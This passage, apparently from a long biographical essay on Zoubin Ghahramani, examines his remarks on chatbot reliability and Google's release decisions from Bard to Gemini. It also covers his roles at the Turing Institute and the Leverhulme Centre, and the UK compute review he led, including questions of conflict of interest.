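These results carry over only partly to a chatbot. Every test had a fixed set of possible answers or labels, so a confidence figure had a clear meaning. A chatbot writes free text, and its probabilities are for the next word or word fragment. It can give a low probability to one phrasing of a fact because there are many other ways to say it. Checking its calibration therefore requires first turning those probabilities into confidence in a claim, and even a correct statement may leave out something the user needed to know.

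### The case for holding back

In November 2022, four months after the Plex paper, Ghahramani explained Google's caution to two news organisations. He told The New York Times that a conversational system could make a mind-blowing demonstration but was not "something that people can use reliably on a daily basis", according to *Google Execs Declare "Code Red" Over Revolutionary New Chat Bot* (2022). He called such systems a good step, but not one that would "really transform society".

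Ghahramani spoke to the Associated Press about generative AI more broadly, meaning systems that produce text, images and other material. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) reported him saying that Google had a stake in "information quality" as well as in generating things. He asked whether the company should let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" and answered no, "not at this stage". He did not think it would be responsible for Google "to be the people driving that".

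In the interviews, Ghahramani made points that together form an argument against wide release, though he did not present them as one. Conversational systems were not dependable enough for daily use, and open access would let people mass-produce material without controls, so it would be irresponsible for Google to lead the way.

The two premises describe different dangers. An unreliable system harms the person who believes its answers, and better calibration would help by showing when to doubt them. Mass production can harm people who never use the system, such as readers of a website full of invented reviews. A more capable model could increase that danger by giving fraudsters more convincing fakes. Plex partly addresses unreliability but not mass production.

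Google's own trials gave some support to the premise about reliability. Google had invited several authors to try a writing assistant based on LaMDA, its conversational language model. Some found it useful for research, such as listing breeds of rabbit and their magical qualities, but its prose was dull and full of clichés. The novelist Robin Sloan told O'Brien that such systems raise high expectations and then disappoint in "a million little ways", though he also believed that Google was being thoughtful and cautious. The novelists' experience fits Ghahramani's contrast between a good demonstration and a dependable tool, but there were too few of them to show how often a system would mislead the public.

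In the same interview, he defended Google's practice of publishing research that others could build on, so he was not arguing for keeping the technology secret. He admitted that it was "a little bit annoying sometimes" to see the excitement over rivals' products when Google had developed much of the technology. Publishing made it easier for someone else to release a product first, even if Google chose to hold back.

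### ChatGPT and the search business

Four weeks after the AP interview, OpenAI released ChatGPT free online, and millions of people tried it. Its popularity showed that people would use an unreliable system, but not that Ghahramani was wrong about reliability, because ChatGPT often gave false answers. People could ask it for a first draft, a list of ideas or computer code, then check the result or accept a few flaws. His remark to the Times set a standard that a search engine or a doctor might need, but that many everyday uses did not require.

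The release also weakened the practical case for restraint. Google could previously believe that withholding its chatbot would delay mass production. Now that people could get much the same thing elsewhere, withholding it prevented less harm and hurt Google more. Ghahramani had objected only to access "without any controls" and "at this stage", which left room for a change of course, but he had not explained which controls would be enough.

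Critics had another explanation for Google's caution, which was that it protected the company's advertising revenue. Grant and Metz, in the Times report that included his remarks, noted that advertising had brought in more than 80 percent of Google's revenue the year before. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who was building a rival search technology, argued that users who got a perfect answer would have no reason to click on an advertisement.

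Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave a more sympathetic version of the commercial argument. According to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*, he told employees that Google faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup". People went to Google for facts, so an error that users forgave in a novelty from OpenAI could damage a product they relied on. On this account, commercial interest and concern about accuracy led Google to the same decision, so an outsider can't tell from the decision alone how much each mattered.

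Google's managers then declared a "code red", moved staff on to new AI products, and introduced a chatbot called Bard in February 2023. If Google had been waiting for reliability, it should have held back until false answers became rare. If it had mainly been protecting its advertising, it had reason to hold back even longer, because a better chatbot would compete more strongly with search.

Two months later, chief executive Sundar Pichai said in an interview that "no one in the field has yet solved" hallucinations, or made-up statements (Fortune, 2023). In July, Debbie Weinstein, who ran Google in Britain, advised people to check Bard's answers with Google's search engine, Fortune (2023) reported in a separate article.

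So competition probably determined the release date, and Google accepted a level of unreliability that Ghahramani had recently given as a reason to wait. His reasons may still have been sincere, since the decision was not his alone and Pichai was personally reshaping the company's AI strategy. But a vice president's view of responsible release had limited influence once the company saw a threat to its main business.

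### PaLM 2 and Gemini

Google merged Brain and DeepMind on 20 April 2023 under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Pichai said the merger would speed up progress, and Alba and Love (2023) described it as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Ghahramani, who had led Brain, became a vice president in the merged laboratory.

Three weeks later, on 10 May, Ghahramani (2023) announced Google's next language model in *Introducing PaLM 2*. He wrote that it was better than its predecessor at reasoning, programming and working in more than 100 languages. The model already powered over 25 Google products and features, including Bard and writing tools in Gmail and Google Docs, although in November he had doubted that people could use conversational systems reliably every day.

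That summer, Google planned to offer Med-PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 trained on medical knowledge, to only a small group of customers, who would help identify safe uses. This was closer to the controlled access Ghahramani had favoured. A wrong medical answer can do more harm than a badly written email, and a small group of known customers is easier to monitor than the public.

At a press briefing he said that "the larger is not always better", according to TechCrunch. Google offered PaLM 2 in four sizes, the smallest of which could run on a phone. The remark fits his long-standing interest in getting more from less, but it was also convenient, because Google did not disclose how many parameters PaLM 2 had. The first PaLM had 540 billion. The remark does not contradict the Plex results, because those compared models of the same design, and a smaller model can beat a larger one if its developers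 improve the training data or the method.

Ghahramani told The Verge that PaLM 2 was an improvement on hallucinations because Google was working hard on "metrics of groundedness and attribution" (*Google announces PaLM 2 AI language model, already powering 25 Google services*). An answer is grounded if a source supports it, and attribution means identifying that source. Users can then check the answer against the source, whereas calibration gives them an estimate of how much to trust it. He gave no figures for the improvement and said the field "still has a ways to go".

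He therefore still thought language models were unreliable, but no longer presented this as a reason to withhold them. He did not explain the change in the announcement or in his quoted remarks. He could have argued that the controls were now adequate, that ordinary users had learned to check the answers, or that holding back had become pointless after ChatGPT. Each argument would have been reasonable, but they have different implications for the next release. If the controls had improved, Google should wait again whenever they are inadequate for a new model, whereas if rivals' releases had made waiting pointless, it might never have a reason to wait unless it was clearly ahead.

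In the same post he wrote that Google was already training Gemini, a model designed from the start to handle images and other material as well as text. Google would release it once the company had "fine-tuned and rigorously tested" it for safety. He did not describe his own part in building Gemini, so the post is not evidence that he led the work. Google later used the name for its main family of models and for its chatbot, previously called Bard.

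### His present role and recent views

Competitors put Google under pressure again in 2026. On 5 August, Google announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become the laboratory's chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, and reports to Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Dean left to co-found a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering.

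Gemini 3.5 Pro was behind schedule, and several senior researchers had gone to rivals. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) also reported that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over an April agreement allowing the Pentagon to use Google's technology. Nolan's account of the changes does not mention Ghahramani, and there is no public sign that his post changed. He remains a vice president of research, but his title does not show which teams he leads or how much say he has over releases. Now that Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini, Ghahramani probably does not make the main decisions about it.

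Ghahramani has kept up his academic interest in uncertainty. In April 2024 he spoke at the launch of the Prob_AI Hub, a British research programme, under the title *A discussion on Probabilistic AI, Large Models, and AI in Industry*. He also spoke at an MIT Technology Review event in 2025. There is no detailed public record of the views he expressed at either event.

Other researchers at Google have continued work on the same problem. Google Research (2025) described studies of how language models convey uncertainty and whether they encode more facts than they express. If they do, calibration is harder, because a wrong answer may mean that the model failed to retrieve a fact, not that it never learned it. Google also said that Gemini 3 was its most factual model yet and had the best results on public tests of factual accuracy. Those tests address the complaint Ghahramani made in 2022, but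 there is no evidence that he directed the work, and high accuracy does not by itself show that a model can detect its own errors.

He has said little in public in 2025 and 2026 about AI for science or the risks of advanced AI. Earlier, he discussed the dangers of confident mistakes, false information and the mass production of material without controls, all of which can arise with systems that have no aims of their own. It is unclear from those remarks how likely he thinks people are to lose control of a much more capable system, or whether he would want Google to stop building one that it could not show was safe.

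## Public roles: the Alan Turing Institute, the Leverhulme Centre and the compute review

Ghahramani has held public roles in Britain alongside his company jobs. By April 2016 he held posts at two new research centres, and in 2022 and 2023 he led a government review of the country's computing power. He was a Google vice president at the time, which raises the question of how independent such advice can be.

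### The Turing Institute and the Leverhulme Centre

Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick) and a public research funder created the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 as the national institute for data science. It added AI to its remit in 2017 on the government's recommendation, according to Third Sector's *The Alan Turing Institute*.

Sources differ on Ghahramani's title at the Alan Turing Institute. His research group, the Cambridge Machine Learning Group, announced in *Cambridge MLG heavily involved with the new Alan Turing Institute* (2016) that he had become the university's liaison director. Later biographies call him the "founding Cambridge director". These are almost certainly two names for one post, which linked one of the five universities to the institute and did not involve running it. None of these sources describes anything he decided or built there. The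 post had ended before he left Uber in 2020.

In August 2025 the institute agreed to a government demand for more defence work, after employees alleged that the technology secretary had threatened to withdraw its funding (Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025)). Its chief executive announced her departure weeks later. In 2026 the institute's public funder found its value for money "not yet satisfactory" and wanted security and defence at the core of its mission (Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*). By 30 November a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money (Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026)).

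The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studies the opportunities and dangers of AI, in the short term and over decades. Cambridge leads it, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, and the Leverhulme Trust funded it with a £10 million grant. Ghahramani became deputy director in January 2016. "We need to understand where this is all leading," he said in the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani appointed Deputy Director of the new Leverhulme Centre* (2016), and he wanted philosophers and social scientists to help guide the technology. He still held the post while at Uber.

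At the centre's launch that October, Stephen Hawking spoke about AI ending poverty or ending civilisation. Ghahramani's remarks from this period concern the narrower question of whether people can trust a machine's decisions. He said in the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Computer says YES (but is it right?)* that trust would be less of an issue if the process behind a decision were more transparent, and he said of machines that make decisions, "when they are unsure, we want them to tell us".

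His Cambridge research group had already built a tool along these lines, the Automatic Statistician, with funding from Google. It searches a data set for patterns, then writes a report that a person can follow, including how uncertain its predictions are. The Leverhulme Centre had a separate project on trust and transparency. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *AI trust & transparency with the Leverhulme Centre* describes the project as studying how AI systems reach decisions and when they may fail. Ghahramani's colleague Adrian Weller worked on that theme. The centre is still active and ran a seminar series from October 2025 to January 2026 on what different cultures want from AI.

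Ghahramani also contributed to the Royal Society's 2017 report *Machine learning*, published a month after he became Uber's chief scientist. The report called on research funders to support work on interpretability, or how well a person can understand why a system gave its answer. It noted that the most accurate methods can be the hardest to interpret. Its other priorities included robustness, privacy, fairness, causality, security and how people and machines work together. It did not list uncertainty separately, but uncertainty overlaps with robustness, because a system that detects an unfamiliar input can ask for help. The report was a joint work, so it is weak evidence of Ghahramani's own views.

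### The compute review

Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, launched the compute review on 13 June 2022 and named Ghahramani to lead it (UK government's *Chancellor launches review of UK’s advanced computing at London Tech Week*). "Compute" here means processors, memory, storage and networks assembled for tasks too big for everyday computers. Ghahramani had to work out how much of it the country would need over the next decade, find cost-effective ways to provide it, and consider how it would help make Britain a "science superpower".

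Four others joined him in September: Anne Trefethen of Oxford University, Graham Spittle of Edinburgh University, Shaheen Sayed of the consultancy Accenture, and Sue Daley of techUK, the technology industry's trade association. None of the five received a fee. They reported in March 2023, a month after Google introduced Bard.

The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) measured Britain's shortage of computing power partly by speed, in calculations per second. A leading smartphone performs about a trillion (10¹²). ARCHER2, Britain's most powerful public machine, performed about 20 petaflops, or 20 × 10¹⁵. Frontier, in the United States, reached 1,102 petaflops, above the exascale threshold of 10¹⁸. Britain had been level with Japan in 2005, but by November 2022 it had only 1.3 percent of the world's capacity and no machine in the top 25.

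The panel also counted accelerators, the specialised chips on which developers train neural networks. The standard model at the time was Nvidia's A100:

| Who had them | A100 accelerators |
|---|---|
| Researchers using British public machines | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Perlmutter, a public machine in the US | 6,000 |
| Leonardo, a European public machine in Italy | 14,000 |
| Meta, in 2022 | 21,400 |

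The foreign public machines served many sciences besides AI, so the gap in AI research was smaller than these figures suggest, but it was still large enough that some researchers used machines abroad. Researchers at Imperial College London and DeepMind used 850,000 accelerator-hours on a German supercomputer to train neural networks that predict how molecules behave. This work would have occupied all 984 A100s in the panel's count for about 36 days, and they were already almost fully booked.

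The panel made ten recommendations, including a ten-year strategy, a national coordinating body, and more training for the engineers who run computing systems. The two most concrete were about hardware.

The compute review's first recommendation was an exascale computer, built in two phases. It called for the government to immediately buy a machine of at least 250 petaflops, then expand it to at least one exaflop by 2026. Researchers would have to rewrite much of their software for the new hardware, and they could do this on the first-phase machine before the government paid for the expansion. Frontier, an exascale computer in the United States, had cost about $600 million.

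The second was an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 top accelerators, open to academics and companies by summer 2023. The panel based this figure on existing supply, spending abroad and the size of recent training runs, but gave no calculation. In one of those runs, French researchers trained the language model BLOOM on 384 A100s over four months. In principle, 3,000 of the same chips could do that in about two weeks. The target would have let academics train and study large models, but not compete with the biggest companies, since Meta already had seven times as many accelerators.

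### What governments did with it

The Conservative government committed £900 million to exascale and AI computing when the review came out, according to techUK's *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published*. In October 2023 it chose Edinburgh as the site of the exascale machine. Labour won the July 2024 election and within a month cancelled £1.3 billion of planned spending, which it said the Conservatives had never funded. Of this, £800 million was for Edinburgh and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource.

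In June 2025 Labour revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. Suppliers had told the panel that an exascale machine takes about 18 months to build after the contract is signed. Even if ministers had signed the contract the day they announced the money, the machine would not have been ready until about December 2026, so the cancellation made the panel's deadline almost impossible to meet.

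The AI Research Resource did better, because two of its machines, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, survived the cuts. Isambard-AI alone has 5,448 accelerators, all newer and faster than the A100, so the government far exceeded the panel's target. It did so two years late, when Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025.

That month the government also published the *UK Compute Roadmap* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), a plan the panel had wanted by spring 2024. Ministers promised up to £2 billion over the coming years and a network of national supercomputing centres. techUK wanted more detail but noted that the roadmap, like the review, treats software, skills and scattered access as obstacles alongside hardware. The department has also looked for a site for another AI Research Resource supercomputer, which would combine different kinds of processor.

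### Industry experts as public advisers

When an MP asked about the panel, the minister Damian Collins said that Ghahramani had strong credentials in both the theory and the applications of computer science, and had worked in the public and private sectors (Parallel Parliament, *Future of Compute Review*, 2022). There is a good argument for choosing someone with industry experience, because by 2022 companies were training most of the largest models, and the people who knew what that required and cost mostly worked for them. British academics had fewer than 1,000 accelerators and could hardly have learned this on their own.

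The argument against is that an adviser's employer may gain or lose from the advice. Google rents out computers through its cloud business, so it could gain if the government told universities to rent more. It also trains very large models, and could lose from rules on who may do so. Even an honest adviser may think first of the company products they use every day.

Some of the panel's advice would have helped cloud companies. The panel called commercial cloud "a key component" of the country's computing, wanted the government to publicise tax credits that make it cheaper, and suggested renting it to meet urgent demand until the AI Research Resource was ready. But it also wrote that cloud could not replace public machines, and that some users complained of high charges for moving data out and of being locked in to one supplier. It recommended lower charges and arrangements that let universities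 use several suppliers. Its main hardware recommendations were for public machines, which give researchers an alternative to renting from Google. Google could still benefit indirectly, since it hires people who learn their skills on such machines.

Other evidence supports the panel's diagnosis, so accepting it doesn't require trusting Ghahramani. In 2021 the Government Office for Science had called for better planning and continued public investment, as had a study by the Turing Institute and the consultancy Technopolis. Labour also revived the Edinburgh machine after cancelling it. The figure of 3,000 accelerators is harder to check because it rested on the panel's judgement.

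A conflict of interest can also affect what advisers leave out. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and three colleagues argued that the panel had failed to plan for responsible use of the computing power. They wanted different levels of access for different users, and wanted AI companies to report their large training runs and perhaps, later, to apply for a licence. They pointed out that compute is a good place to apply rules because it is centralised, easy to measure and hard to copy. They wrote that the panel had acknowledged "novel risks" from AI only in a short paragraph with no practical recommendations (GovAI (2023)).

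The panel suggested research into ways of verifying how developers use compute to train advanced systems, but none of its ten recommendations covers the subject. A submission of evidence, *Future of compute review*, had urged the government to take a more active part in how people use large-scale compute. The omission suited Google, which would have been one of the companies reporting its training runs.

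That isn't evidence that Google caused it. The government had asked about the supply of computing, not about regulation, and four other people shared responsibility for the result. One of the five critics, Girish Sastry, worked at OpenAI, which would have had to report its training runs too. People in industry can evidently recommend rules that would burden their own employers, although licences may suit a large company if they keep out smaller rivals.

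Universities had interests as well. Edinburgh and Cambridge, which each had a member of staff on the panel, both became sites for the new machines. The exascale recommendation did not name a site, and there is no sign that either panel member influenced the choice. Still, a university that receives a supercomputer worth hundreds of millions of pounds gains from the advice just as a company does, and people tend to worry less about universities' interests than companies'.

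A register of interests for the five panel members would have taken little work and helped readers judge all this. The government printed Ghahramani's Google title beside his signature, and said in its launch announcement that he had "advised a number of AI and machine learning companies", but did not name them. Job titles also don't show whether an adviser owns shares in a company that sells computing. Some public bodies publish more. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST register of members' interests* names companies its members are involved with and what they do. The research funder ARIA (2026) updates its register every quarter, though it keeps personal shareholdings private.

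The case for such a list has grown stronger since. In December 2025 a minister answering a question about Google DeepMind's planned automated laboratory and the use of its models in public services described a non-binding agreement between the company and the science and technology department (Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025)). The department also oversees compute policy. There is no evidence that Ghahramani was involved in the agreement, but a Google executive who advised the department now would have a more direct conflict of interest than he had in 2022.
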